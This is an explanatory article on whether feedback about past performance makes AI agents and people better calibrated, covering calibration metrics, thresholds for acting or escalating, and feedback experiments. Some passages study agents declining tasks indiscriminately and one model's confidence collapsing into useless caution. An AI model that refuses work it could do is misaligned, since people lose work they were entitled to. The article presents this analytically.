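# Does telling an AI model its track record make it behave more cautiously?

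## What would it mean for feedback to make a judge more cautious?

A judge is well calibrated when the probabilities it states match how often the events happen. For example, a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days to which she gives a 70% chance of rain. People who state probabilities are usually overconfident. For more than half a century, psychologists have tried to correct this with feedback, which means showing people how their earlier judgments turned out. Whether feedback works is now also a question for language models, the AI systems that produce text and computer code. Engineers run these models as agents, which work through long tasks on their own, and an agent that overestimates its chances of success will take on tasks it should decline.

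Suppose a coding agent has failed five of its last ten tasks, and an engineer adds this record to its instructions before the eleventh. The agent can attempt the new task, decline it (abstention), or pass it to a person or a more reliable system (escalation). The engineer hopes the record will make the agent decline or escalate when it is likely to fail, and carry on as before when it is not.

A failure rate of about half is realistic. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. An agent may also need to be told how often it fails, because models can overestimate their own success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models of the time 100 difficult software tasks, then had the same models review the finished patches and estimate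 the chance that each was correct. Google's Gemini 3 Pro estimated a 77% chance on average for its patches, but only 22% of them worked.

### Scoring ten judgments

Suppose the agent stated its probability of success before each of its ten tasks. It said 90% six times and 80% four times.

| Stated confidence | Tasks | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 4 | 2 | 67% |
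| 80% | 4 | 1 | 3 | 25% |

Overconfidence is mean stated confidence minus success rate. The agent's mean confidence is (6 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.8)/10 = 0.86 and its success rate is 0.50, so it is overconfident by 36 percentage points.

An average like this can hide large errors, because errors in opposite directions cancel. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, studied when models hand decisions to people. They inferred from the behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini that it rated its own accuracy at 80% on average, against a true 78%. But the model underrated itself by 38 points on one class of loan applications and overrated itself by 27 points on one class of possibly toxic comments.

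Expected calibration error, or ECE, prevents some of this cancelling. One groups the cases by stated confidence, takes the size of the gap between confidence and success rate in each group, ignoring its direction, and averages the gaps with larger groups counting for more. The agent's gaps are 0.233 in the 90% group and 0.55 in the 80% group, so its ECE is 0.6 × 0.233 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.36. This equals its overconfidence only because it was too sure in both groups. (Opposite errors on two subjects can still cancel inside one group, so a low ECE over a mixed bag of tasks is weaker evidence than it looks.)

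The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with success counting as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. At 90%, a success adds 0.01 to the total and a failure adds 0.81; at 80%, they add 0.04 and 0.64. The ten tasks total 4 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 + 0.04 + 3 × 0.64 = 3.62, which gives a Brier score of 0.362. A judge who had answered "50%" every time would have scored 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a judge gets the best expected score by stating the probability she actually believes.

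None of these numbers isolates the agent's ability to tell the tasks it will complete from the tasks it won't. That ability is called discrimination, or resolution, which Tversky (1992), in *Decision Under Conflict*, describes as distinguishing events that occur from events that do not. The usual measure for language models is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. The agent's five successes and five failures make 25 pairs. In 12 of them the success had 90% and the failure 80%, in 2 it was the other way round, and 11 are ties. AUROC is therefore (12 + 5.5)/25 = 0.70, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. The reviewing models of Kaddour and colleagues scored between 0.51 and 0.58.

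The Brier score mixes calibration and discrimination, as Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, explain, together with a part that the judge cannot control, the variability of the event itself. In the standard decomposition,

Brier score = variability + calibration error − discrimination.

Variability is the overall success rate times the failure rate, here 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The calibration term is the weighted mean of the squared gaps between confidence and success rate, 0.154. The discrimination term is the weighted mean of the squared distances between each group's success rate and the overall rate, 0.042. The Brier score is therefore 0.250 + 0.154 − 0.042 = 0.362, as before. If the agent had said 67% instead of 90% and 25% instead of 80%, the calibration term would have been zero and the Brier score would have dropped to 0.208. AUROC would have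 stayed at 0.70, because the order of the tasks would not have changed.

A judge can be perfectly calibrated and have no discrimination at all. Stone and Opel borrow an example from the psychologists Varda Liberman and Amos Tversky, in which a doctor gives a 50% chance of a boy whenever parents ask about the sex of their unborn child. The doctor is perfectly calibrated, since about half of newborns are boys. But the forecasts are worthless because boys and girls all get the same number, which makes the AUROC 0.5.

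Stone and Opel compare this doctor with a second one, who makes extreme forecasts and is often wrong. Suppose she predicts a boy with 100% confidence in half of the cases and a girl with 100% confidence in the other half, and is right 70% of the time. Her Brier score is 0.30, worse than the first doctor's 0.25, but she is the better one to consult because her forecasts can be corrected. Anyone who has her record can read her "100%" chance of a boy as 70% and her "0%" as 30%, which improves her score to 0.21. No such correction can make the first doctor's forecasts informative.

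Discrimination figures from experiments on people and on models do not always measure the same thing, because some concern predictions of an outside event and others concern predictions of one's own correctness. A doctor who gives some babies a 75% chance of being a boy and others 25% may discriminate well between boys and girls. But if she is asked how likely she is to be right, she will answer 75% every time, which counts as no discrimination on the usual index. Stone and Opel avoided this problem by asking people about the outside event. For an agent deciding whether to attempt a task, however, the event that matters is its own success.

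### What the engineer can tell the agent

The engineer could give three kinds of feedback on the same run of tasks. Outcome feedback reports, case by case, what happened or what the right answer was, as in "Your patch for task 7 failed its tests." Calibration feedback compares stated confidence with accuracy over many cases, as in "On your last ten tasks you gave yourself an 86% chance on average, and you succeeded at five." Stone and Opel call this performance feedback, a term they also use for feedback about discrimination. Environmental feedback gives information about the subject matter rather than the agent's judgment, as in "In this repository, patches that touch the date format usually break the billing module." Stone and Opel's example is telling a doctor that a high fever goes with pneumonia.

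The difference matters because it affects what even an ideal judge could do with each sentence. The calibration sentence gives a reason to lower every number, but no reason to lower the number for task eleven more than for task twelve. The billing sentence identifies particular tasks as risky and leaves open whether the agent was too sure of itself in general. A judge could learn both things from outcome feedback, but it would have to remember the confidence given in each case and look for a pattern in the failures.

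The line in the opening case, "You failed five of your last ten tasks", is incomplete calibration feedback because it counts outcomes but leaves out the agent's confidence. An agent that had expected to succeed half the time would learn only that its expectation was accurate. A complete track record lists each answer or attempt with its stated confidence and outcome.

Ten cases are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If an agent succeeds at five tasks out of ten, a 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 19% to 81%. An average over different kinds of tasks is misleading about each kind. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports that OpenAI's agents handled 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. An agent that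 took a single pooled figure at face value would be too cautious about the checks and not cautious enough about the coding. A record broken down by type of task would give it some information about which tasks to avoid.

A language model can also get feedback in two ways, through its context or through training. In-context feedback is a track record in the text that the model reads. It does not change the model's weights (the numbers, fixed in training, that determine how it responds), and its effect ends when the text is gone. Trained feedback turns outcomes into rewards or examples that change the weights, so the model may later behave differently even without a track record in its context. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses trained feedback, applying the same scoring rule to evaluate models and to train one.

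The study closest to the engineer's experiment is *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), which gave models feedback in context. Each model received nine small programming contracts, one at a time. A contract paid $1 if the model's code passed the tests and cost $1 if it failed. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and was told the result. All of this stayed in the model's context for later contracts.

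The model received feedback only on contracts it accepted, so its feedback never included contracts it had wrongly declined. The model's instructions also included advice to treat earlier failures on accepted contracts as a sign of overconfidence and to be more careful in future. If the model became more careful, the cause may have been its record, this advice, or both.

### When to act, decline or hand over

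Low confidence stops a judge from acting only if there is a threshold below which the judge declines or asks for help. The right threshold depends on the stakes.

Let an attempt gain G if it succeeds and lose L if it fails, let declining be worth zero, and let p be the probability of success. The expected value of acting is pG − (1 − p)L. It exceeds zero when p(G + L) > L, which gives the rule: act when

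p > L/(G + L).

In Barkan and colleagues' contracts, G and L are both $1, so a model maximizes expected profit by accepting any contract that is more than 50% likely to succeed. If failure costs $3 instead, the threshold is 75%, and at $4 it is 80%.

Several recent proposals for grading language models apply this rule in reverse, choosing the threshold first and then setting the penalty that produces it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a mistake. With G = 1 and L = t/(1 − t), the rule gives a threshold of t, so a threshold of 75% needs a penalty of 3 points. That paper's preprint misprints the penalty as 2, as *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) points out. A penalty of 2 would make it worth answering from 67%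 confidence upwards.

Declining does not have to score zero. One of the instructions in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0.75 for "I don't know" and 0 for a mistake. No answer loses points, yet the threshold is again 75%, because it depends only on the differences between the scores. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* uses a third version, with 1 − τ for a correct answer, −τ for a mistake and 0 for abstaining, so answering has the higher expected score when p is above τ. It also warns that the rule gives the model an incentive but does not ensure that the model has the right value of p, which applies to all of these schemes.

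Now let the agent hand the task to a person, who succeeds with probability h and whose time costs c. Handing over is worth hG − (1 − h)L − c. Acting alone is worth more when p(G + L) > h(G + L) − c, that is, when

p > h − c/(G + L).

Suppose G = L = 1, the person succeeds nine times in ten, and handing over reduces the payoff by 0.4. Handing over is then worth 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.4 on average, compared with zero for declining, so the agent should act alone only if p is above 0.9 − 0.4/2 = 0.7. At p = 0.6, acting alone is worth 0.2 on average, which is better than declining but worse than handing over. At p = 0.8, it is worth 0.6, so the agent should act alone. Being able to hand over to a competent person therefore raises the threshold for acting alone from 0.5 to 0.7, without changing what the agent believes about itself.

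This second formula applies only when handing over is better than declining. If the person succeeds at just 60% of such tasks, handing over is worth 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.4 = −0.2, so the agent chooses between acting and declining, with a threshold of 0.5. A large penalty for mistakes can have the same effect. With L = 9 and the original colleague, handing over is worth 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.4 = −0.4, and the agent should decline any task it has less than a 90% chance of getting right. In every case, the threshold for acting alone is the higher of the values given by the two formulas.

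The literature on escalation uses special cases of the formula above. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju set the threshold at 1 minus the ratio of the penalty for asking to the penalty for an error, so if an error is four times as bad as asking, the threshold is 75%. This is the formula with G = 0 and h = 1, because their tasks treat the person's own decision as the truth. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) considers a small model that can hand over to a larger one, which can also make mistakes. The threshold is h − c/L once the small model has finished its work, and higher before then because continuing would take more computation.

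Shaikh's basic model also assumes that the helper's chance of success, h, does not depend on the signs of trouble the small model has detected. This assumption is convenient but often doubtful. If the agent fails because a task is poorly specified, the person may well fail too, and h should then be lower for the tasks the agent is most likely to hand over.

### Three ways to attempt less

Feedback could lower the agent's confidence on every task, or it could raise the threshold. It could also help the agent distinguish the tasks it will fail from the rest, lowering its confidence only on the ones it will fail.

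We can try each on the ten tasks, with G = L = 1 and nobody for the agent to ask. The agent's estimates of 90% and 80% are all above the 50% threshold, so it attempts every task and earns 5 − 5 = 0. Suppose calibration feedback lowers every estimate by 36 points. The 90% estimates fall to 54%, which is still above the threshold, and the 80% estimates fall to 44%, which is below it. The agent now attempts six tasks and earns 4 − 2 = 2, because it avoids three failures and gives up one success.

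Suppose instead that its estimates stay the same while the threshold rises to 0.86. It attempts the same six tasks and earns the same 2, so the two changes look identical from the outside. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that, in general, a constant bias in confidence has the same effect on behavior as an equal and opposite shift in the threshold. A judge who overrates every chance by 36 points and uses a threshold of 0.5 behaves just like an unbiased judge who acts on anything above 14%. If a model attempts fewer tasks after seeing its record, then, we can't tell from the attempts alone whether its confidence has dropped or its threshold has risen, and we have to ask for its confidence as well.

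Both changes stop every attempt between the old line and the new one, good or bad, so they help only if the success rate in that band is below L/(G + L). The success rate among the 80s was 25%, so declining them was a gain. Subtracting 45 points when 36 would be enough puts the 90s below the line too. The agent then declines everything, which avoids five failures but gives up five successes, and its net gain is back at zero. A measure that counts only failed attempts would still rate this as the best possible result.

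Only better sorting is sure to stop bad attempts without stopping good ones, provided that it moves failures below the threshold. If feedback enabled the agent to recognise one of the two failures among its 90s, and to lower its confidence below the threshold on that task alone, it would attempt nine tasks, keep all five successes and earn 5 − 4 = 1. If it did the same for all five failures, it would earn 5. Reordering tasks that all stay above the threshold can raise AUROC, but it changes no decision.

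Kaddour and colleagues looked for this difference using an instruction to hunt for bugs instead of a track record. When told to search for flaws before giving an estimate, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its confidence by 12 points on patches that failed and by 11 on patches that worked. Its calibration error (ECE) improved from 0.42 to 0.30, but its discrimination did not improve. A simple statistical correction of the original estimates reduced the ECE to 0.01, so the bug hunt provided no benefit beyond what that correction could. Claude Opus 4.5 lowered its confidence by 16 points on failures and 8 on successes, and its discrimination (AUROC) rose from 0.55 to 0.64. This is the desired pattern, but with only 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

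The same experiments include an example of useless caution. When Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates during the work, Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its true success rate of 27%. Over the same stretch, its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from chance. Claude had become much more doubtful about its successes and failures alike.

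In the contract experiment, too, most of the benefit came from attempting less. Some models, including the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, earned far more on the ninth contract than on the first, though their AUROC had risen only slightly and their stated confidence had fallen only modestly. Barkan and colleagues found that the models were risk averse and wanted better than even odds before accepting a contract, so the modest fall in confidence was enough to make them decline many contracts. The extra profit depended on the models' existing ability to tell which contracts they could solve. Half of the contracts were solvable, so a model that declined at random would have earned nothing on average, however many it turned down.

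## Do people become better calibrated when they learn how things turned out?

The simplest way to try to correct overconfidence is to tell people how each of their judgments turned out. This sometimes works, mostly when the judgments are all of one kind. But the people it helps tend to become less confident in all their judgments, and they seldom get better at telling which ones are likely to be wrong.

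### Twenty inflation forecasts

In *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, Niu and Harvey (2022) showed people a country's inflation figures for 2009 to 2018 and asked them to forecast the figure for 2019. They didn't name the country, so that people could rely only on the figures. Each person then stated the chance, from 0 to 100%, that their forecast was within 20% of the true figure. For example, if inflation was 2%, any forecast between 1.6% and 2.4% counted as correct.

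Everyone did this for 20 countries. After each of the first ten, one group saw the true figure next to their forecast. That group got no feedback on the last ten, and the other group got none at all. Niu and Harvey dropped 15 people whose forecasts were extreme and analysed the remaining 87, of whom 46 had received feedback.

| Group | Measure | First ten countries | Last ten countries |
|---|---|---|---|
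| Feedback on first ten | Mean confidence | 49% | 47% |
| Feedback on first ten | Overconfidence | 24 points | 24 points |
| No feedback | Mean confidence | 56% | 60% |
| No feedback | Overconfidence | 29 points | 38 points |

Feedback reduced overconfidence only relative to the group that got none. People who got feedback were as overconfident on the last ten countries as on the first ten. People without feedback grew more confident as they went along, which produced a 14-point difference between the groups on the last ten. That difference is much harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.007) than the 5-point difference on the first ten, which could easily be chance. The groups' mean confidence already differed by 3 points on the first country, before anyone had seen an outcome.

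Niu and Harvey's explanation is that people expect to improve with practice, and that without feedback nothing corrects this expectation. An earlier experiment by Paese and Sniezek, which Pulford and Colman (1997) describe in *Overconfidence*, fits this explanation. People who predicted the performance of professional baseball players became more confident with practice but no more accurate.

People's confidence was poor even with feedback. On the last ten countries, their Brier score was 0.28, compared with 0.36 for the other group (lower is better). Only about a quarter of the forecasts were correct, so answering "25%" every time would have scored about 0.19.

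Feedback also changed the forecasts themselves. Most people expected inflation to be higher than it was, and feedback cut the average overestimate from 0.38 to 0.22 percentage points. But it also made the forecasts more erratic, which cancelled out the improvement, so the average error, ignoring direction, was 0.88 points in both groups. Niu and Harvey suggest that people who saw the outcomes realised how much inflation fluctuates and tried to imitate the fluctuations. They would have done better to ignore the fluctuations and forecast the average of each country's ten past figures, which gives an average error of 0.75 points.

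### Learning or extra effort

Feedback could improve judgments because people learn from it, or they may just try harder because they know their mistakes are about to appear on the screen. An experiment that gives feedback throughout can't separate these two effects.

Niu and Harvey withdrew the feedback halfway to test whether people had learned from it. If it had only made them try harder, its benefit should have faded over the last ten countries. The study also needed a group that got no feedback in either half, because practice or tiredness could change people's confidence over time. The difference between the groups did not shrink, so Niu and Harvey conclude that people had learned.

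In the second half, Niu and Harvey paid everyone a bonus of 10 pence for each correct forecast. If the group without feedback had merely been making too little effort, the bonus should have helped it catch up, but it fell further behind. This supports their conclusion, though less strongly than if the bonus had rewarded realistic confidence rather than close forecasts. The second half followed directly after the first, so they leave open whether the benefit of feedback would survive a break of hours or days.

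### Lower confidence, no better sorting

What had people learned? Inflation was much easier to forecast for some countries than for others, and Niu and Harvey checked how overconfidence varied with this. They fitted a straight line for each group:

with feedback: overconfidence = 0.48 − 0.01 × D

without feedback: overconfidence = 0.57 − 0.01 × D

The paper calls D "difficulty", but the numbers only make sense if D is the percentage of forecasts that were correct, so a high D means an easy country. For a country where 10% of forecasts were correct, the lines give an overconfidence of 38 points with feedback and 47 without. For a country where 50% were correct, they give −2 and 7. People were far too confident about the hard countries, and their confidence was roughly right for the easy ones, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect. Feedback lowered overconfidence by 9 points at every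 level of difficulty.

If people state the same confidence for every country, the slope will be −0.01, because overconfidence (confidence minus D) falls by one point for each extra point of D. The two lines also start at 0.48 and 0.57, close to the groups' mean confidence of 48% and 58%. So people in both groups were about as confident on the hard countries as on the easy ones, but those with feedback were less confident overall.

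For the coding agent's ten tasks, this is like subtracting the same amount from every estimate. Niu and Harvey similarly say that feedback helped people judge how often they were right on average, but not which forecasts were easier or harder. Their lines use averages for each country, so they can't show whether a given person had some sense of which forecasts were good. But in their larger second experiment, with 388 people, feedback again lowered the line without tilting it.

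*The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition* (Haddara and Rahnev, 2022) found the same division in judgments about what people see. In the first experiment, 443 people each completed 330 trials. In each trial, they looked at a grid of 49 letters for half a second, judged whether it held more Xs or more Os, and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. About half of them saw the word "correct" or "wrong" after each rating.

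In Haddara and Rahnev's study, feedback did not make people any better at giving higher confidence ratings to their right answers than to their wrong ones. The group with feedback scored 1.23 on a measure of this ability and the group without it scored 1.33, a difference small enough to be chance. But feedback did make people's general confidence match their skill more closely. The correlation between confidence and skill across people was 0.27 with feedback, compared with 0.01 without it. The confidence scale did not use probabilities, so these results can't show whether either group was overconfident.

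The improvement did not carry over to a new but very similar task. The same people then judged, without feedback, whether a grid held more red or blue circles, and the correlation was close to zero in both groups. The benefit did last in the inflation experiment, but the task there stayed the same.

Haddara and Rahnev also tested whether more time would help. In a second experiment, 60 people judged 500 grids a day for seven days, and feedback still did not improve their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

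*The calibration and resolution of confidence in perceptual judgments* (Baranski and Petrusic, 1994) reports an older experiment with the opposite result. Twenty students judged which of two short lines on a screen was nearer to a central mark, or farther from it. Feedback made their confidence better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, but had no reliable effect on their calibration. Confidence accounted for 8.7% of the variation in whether answers were right among students with feedback, and 1.6% among those without. Students without feedback had reported low confidence on many easy comparisons that they got right. Average overconfidence was, if anything, higher with feedback (10 points) than without it (4 points).

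Haddara and Rahnev's result deserves more weight, because Baranski and Petrusic tested only twenty students. But a difference between the tasks may matter. Baranski and Petrusic mixed easy comparisons, which students got right 88% of the time, with hard ones, which they got right 59% of the time. In Haddara and Rahnev's first experiment, every grid of letters had the same majority of 30 to 19, so difficulty varied less. Feedback may therefore help people sort their judgments when they see many cases and some are visibly harder than others. The inflation forecasts also varied in difficulty, but people saw only ten outcomes, compared with nearly 400 in the experiment with the lines.

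### Related and unrelated questions

Niu and Harvey also reviewed the earlier experiments, whose results seem to conflict. They argue that outcome feedback improves calibration when all the questions are of one type, but not when the questions are unrelated or concern simple perception. The table gives the results of four of these experiments, by Winman and Juslin (1993), Subbotin (1996), Keren (1988) and Zakay (1992).

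| Experiment | Question | Bias before feedback | Effect of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winman and Juslin | Which cause of death is more common in Sweden? | Overconfident | Bias disappeared |
| Winman and Juslin | Which weight is heavier? | Underconfident | None |
| Subbotin | Which European capital or country is larger? (easy pairs) | Underconfident | Bias shrank |
| Subbotin | The same, with hard pairs | Overconfident | None |
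| Subbotin | Unrelated questions | Either | None |
| Keren | General knowledge | Overconfident | None |
| Keren | Is the gap on the left or the right? | Underconfident | None |
| Zakay | General knowledge, on a computer | Overconfident | Bias shrank |
| Zakay | General knowledge, on paper | Overconfident | None |

The pattern has less support for overconfidence than Niu and Harvey's summary suggests. Subbotin's questions about Europe were closely related, yet feedback on them corrected only underconfidence, and people stayed overconfident about the hard pairs. Winman and Juslin's question about causes of death is the only case in the table where feedback on related questions reduced overconfidence. Their evidence is good, because a comparison group without feedback stayed overconfident throughout and the benefit lasted after they withdrew the feedback. Theirs is the only earlier study to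 separate learning from effort in this way.

Niu and Harvey also count an experiment by Benson and Önkal (1992) as support for the pattern. Over four weeks, people predicted the winners of 55 college football games a week. From the second week on, one group began each week by looking at its previous predictions and probabilities next to the actual scores. The group's average bias fell, but its Brier scores and calibration got worse and its discrimination did not change. These changes are not clear evidence about feedback, because no group predicted the games without it. Practice might have caused the same changes, or the later games might have been harder to predict.

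Zakay's computer result is the one exception among the unrelated questions. It is weak evidence against the pattern, because each of his groups had only ten people and the difference between the computer and paper versions was barely significant.

Pulford and Colman ran a larger test with unrelated questions. They read 150 students 20 questions from the board game Trivial Pursuit, such as what flavour the liqueur Grand Marnier is (orange). Some students got only hard questions, others only medium ones and others only easy ones. Half of the students heard the right answer after each question, and this had no significant effect on their accuracy, confidence or overconfidence.

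Students given hard questions became less overconfident whether or not they got feedback. Their overconfidence was 13 points on the first five questions, 18 on the next five, and about zero on the last ten. Pulford and Colman infer that these students could tell for themselves that they were doing badly, which is plausible because people often know when they are guessing. But Pulford and Colman do not mention shuffling the questions, so the last ten may have been less misleading.

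Feedback can greatly change people's confidence in their trivia answers when it surprises them. Pulford and Colman describe a 1987 experiment in which Arkes, Christensen, Lai and Blumer varied how difficult the practice questions seemed. People who thought they were doing well and then learned they had done badly overcorrected and became underconfident. People who already knew they were doing badly changed much less.

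Feedback doesn't always correct overconfidence, even when the questions are related. *Unskilled and optimistic* cites research by Massey, Simmons and Armor, which found that football fans remain overconfident about their team even though they predict its results every week and find out whether they were right. Their desire for the team to win may outweigh what they have seen.

Relatedness may matter because people can learn from related questions without tracking their confidence. Suppose a woman is right about 60% of the time when she is 80% sure, whatever the subject. To learn from unrelated questions that her 80% should be 60%, she would have to keep a tally of how sure she was each time. If every question is about causes of death in Sweden, she only has to notice that she keeps getting them wrong. Pulford and Colman make a similar point about difficulty, that when hard and easy questions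 are mixed, a wrong answer to one is little guide to the next. Calibration feedback reduced overconfidence in Stone and Opel's experiment, perhaps because it supplies this tally. None of the experiments above tests this explanation directly.

### Why one outcome teaches so little

Much of what psychologists know about learning from outcomes comes from experiments on multiple-cue learning, in which people predict a quantity from several pieces of information, or cues. For example, they might predict students' exam marks from their earlier marks, coursework and absences, and learn the actual mark after each prediction. In their review of this work, Niu and Harvey report that people generally fail to learn from outcomes when there are more than two or three cues, or when a cue's effect is nonlinear. In the more complex tasks, outcome feedback can even make predictions worse.

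Learning a single outcome can lead someone to adopt a worse prediction rule. Suppose a teacher predicts exam marks by giving equal weight to last year's exam and coursework, when the best weights are 0.7 for the exam and 0.3 for coursework. One student got 70 in last year's exam and 50 for coursework, so the teacher predicts 60, while the best rule gives 64. The student has a cold on the day and gets 55. The teacher learns that her prediction was 5 marks too high, although the best rule would have put it 4 marks higher. If she changed her weights to fit this student's result, she would cut the weight on the exam from 0.5 to 0.25, moving it further from 0.7.

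Even without bad luck, one result would not be enough to show the teacher how to improve her predictions. If the student had got exactly 64, she would have learned that her prediction was 4 marks too low. She could correct that by giving more weight to the exam, giving more weight to coursework or adding 4 marks to every prediction, but this one result would give her no reason to prefer any of these.

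Psychologists have disagreed about the main reason people struggle to learn from outcomes. Todd and Hammond argued in 1965 that the problem is the feedback, because an outcome doesn't show people what to change. Berndt Brehmer argued in 1980 that people lack the mental abilities needed for tasks that involve chance.

Experiments on taking advice help to decide between the two explanations. The cues in these experiments are other people's estimates of the quantity that the judge has to predict. Suppose one colleague predicts a mark of 58 for the student, another predicts 70, and the result is 55. Chance still affects the mark, but the teacher now has a reason to trust the first colleague a little more and the second a little less. In experiments by Fischer and Harvey (1999) and by Harries and Harvey (2000), people learned faster from advice than they do in the usual task. If Brehmer were right,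 the two tasks should be about equally hard, so Niu and Harvey take the result as support for Todd and Hammond.

Brehmer's explanation may still be partly right. Brehmer and Kuylenstierna (1978), in *Task information and performance in probabilistic inference tasks*, gave people tasks with a single cue and told them that chance was involved, but this did not change their strategies as hoped. Todd and Hammond's explanation does not obviously cover this failure, because people cannot be confused about which cue to reweight when there is only one.

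People can learn some things from outcomes even in complicated tasks. *Cue Discovery in Probabilistic Environments* reports two studies in which 36 students predicted the behaviour of a computer display that depended on four to six cues. The students did not know about several of the cues at the start and discovered them from the outcomes. Learning that a cue matters may be easier than learning how much weight to give it.

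The same difficulty could explain why feedback lowers confidence more readily than it improves discrimination. A person can learn that only a quarter of her inflation forecasts are correct by doing little more than noticing that most of them miss. Learning which forecasts to doubt is a multiple-cue problem, because she has to work out which features of a country's past inflation go with a miss, such as large jumps or a recent change of direction. Each outcome is noisy evidence about which features matter.

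People sometimes stay overconfident even when the questions are all of one type and, on Niu and Harvey's pattern, feedback should help. In experiments by Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, people used five cues to judge whether a prospective juror favoured physician-assisted suicide, and they remained highly overconfident despite feedback. They could also look at the predictions of a statistical equation that classified 77% of the jurors correctly, but they seldom did, and their own judgments were less accurate than the equation's.

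## Does it help to tell people how overconfident they have been?

Calibration feedback shows people how their confidence compares with their accuracy, which they would otherwise have to track themselves. It often reduces overconfidence, and a single session can be enough. But people tend to lower their confidence in all their answers, even where it was about right, and they sometimes ignore the feedback.

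### A graph of one's own mistakes

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 general-knowledge questions each. For each question, people chose between two answers and stated the probability that their choice was right. After each session, they received their Brier score, their overconfidence, and a graph of how often they had been right at each level of confidence. An experimenter then discussed the results with them for five to ten minutes. Their calibration improved considerably, and almost all of the improvement followed the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions had the same result.

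The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others. About a third of the people already seemed well calibrated on some tasks before training. Pulford and Colman object that the subjects were just 12 acquaintances of the experimenters, but the two experiments together trained 24 people.

Between three months and a year later, 15 of the 24 trained people answered 500 questions, such as whether Las Vegas or Miami has more people. *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) compared them with 12 untrained people. The untrained people were overconfident by 6 points, and the trained people were underconfident by 3. The untrained people said they were certain of 22% of their answers, and 15% of those were wrong. The trained people said they were certain of 10% of theirs, and 4% of those were wrong.

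Both groups were poor at adjusting their confidence to the difficulty of the question. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had sorted the questions into hard and easy in advance, by how close the two populations, distances or dates were. They divided each person's rise in confidence from hard to easy questions by the rise in accuracy, so someone who adjusted fully would have a ratio of 1. The ratio averaged 0.37 for untrained people and 0.30 for trained people, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At the trained group's average, a person whose accuracy was 20 percentage points higher on easy questions would be only about 6 points more confident on them.

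For this reason, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff warn that the trained group may just have been lucky in how hard its test was. They estimate that trained people would be neither over- nor underconfident on a test where they got 63% of the answers right. For untrained people, the figure is 78%. The trained group got 67% right, the same as in its last round of training. On a much easier test, the untrained people might have judged their own accuracy better than the trained group did.

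### Feedback about discrimination

Benson and Önkal (1992), in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, gave some football forecasters feedback on their calibration and others feedback on their discrimination, meaning how well their probabilities separated events that happened from events that didn't. Calibration feedback improved forecasters' calibration, mainly by reducing their overconfidence, but it didn't improve their discrimination. Discrimination feedback didn't improve either one.

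This is not surprising, because a discrimination score contains no information about football. A forecaster can learn that her 80% picks win no more often than her 60% picks without learning which features of the teams should have made her less sure.

The outcomes of people's forecasts give them some information about how overconfident they have been. *Effects of feedback on probabilistic forecasts of stock prices* (Önkal and Muradoğlu, 1995) found that every type of feedback improved calibration, but only some types improved forecasting skill, including outcomes laid out in the same format as the forecasts.

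One experiment seems to contradict Benson and Önkal. Sharp, Cutler and Penrod (1988) gave people personal feedback on a general-knowledge test and found that it improved discrimination but not calibration. Stone and Opel suspect that the improvement was not real. People in that experiment had to come up with their own answers and left more than a third of the questions blank, so each person gave few judgments. Feedback may have led them to use a greater variety of probabilities, which raises the discrimination index even if people are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

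### Calibration feedback or an art lecture

Stone and Opel compared calibration feedback with environmental feedback on the same task. They showed 84 students 100 slides of artworks and named two periods of art history for each slide, such as Medieval and Renaissance. The students stated the probability that the work came from the later period. Half of the slides were hard and half were easy, based on other students' scores. Everyone first heard a short explanation of calibration, and the three most accurate students won $20 each.

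The students then spent 45 minutes in one of three groups. In the first, each student received a calibration graph of her own 100 answers. An experimenter explained it for a few minutes and suggested improvements, especially avoiding extreme probabilities where appropriate. The second group heard a lecture on how to recognise each period. The third did an unrelated task. All the students then judged 100 new slides, and the first two groups had their graphs or lecture notes in front of them.

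| Group | Slides | Correct | Overconfidence (points) | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration feedback | Hard | 56% → 58% | 18.8 → 10.6 | 0.048 → 0.039 |
| Calibration feedback | Easy | 73% → 75% | 4.2 → −2.2 | 0.106 → 0.116 |
| Art lecture | Hard | 57% → 71% | 17.6 → 18.4 | 0.054 → 0.092 |
| Art lecture | Easy | 74% → 81% | 4.1 → 11.2 | 0.109 → 0.141 |
| Neither | Hard | 58% → 60% | 18.8 → 16.8 | 0.055 → 0.056 |
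| Neither | Easy | 75% → 79% | 4.9 → 2.3 | 0.112 → 0.135 |

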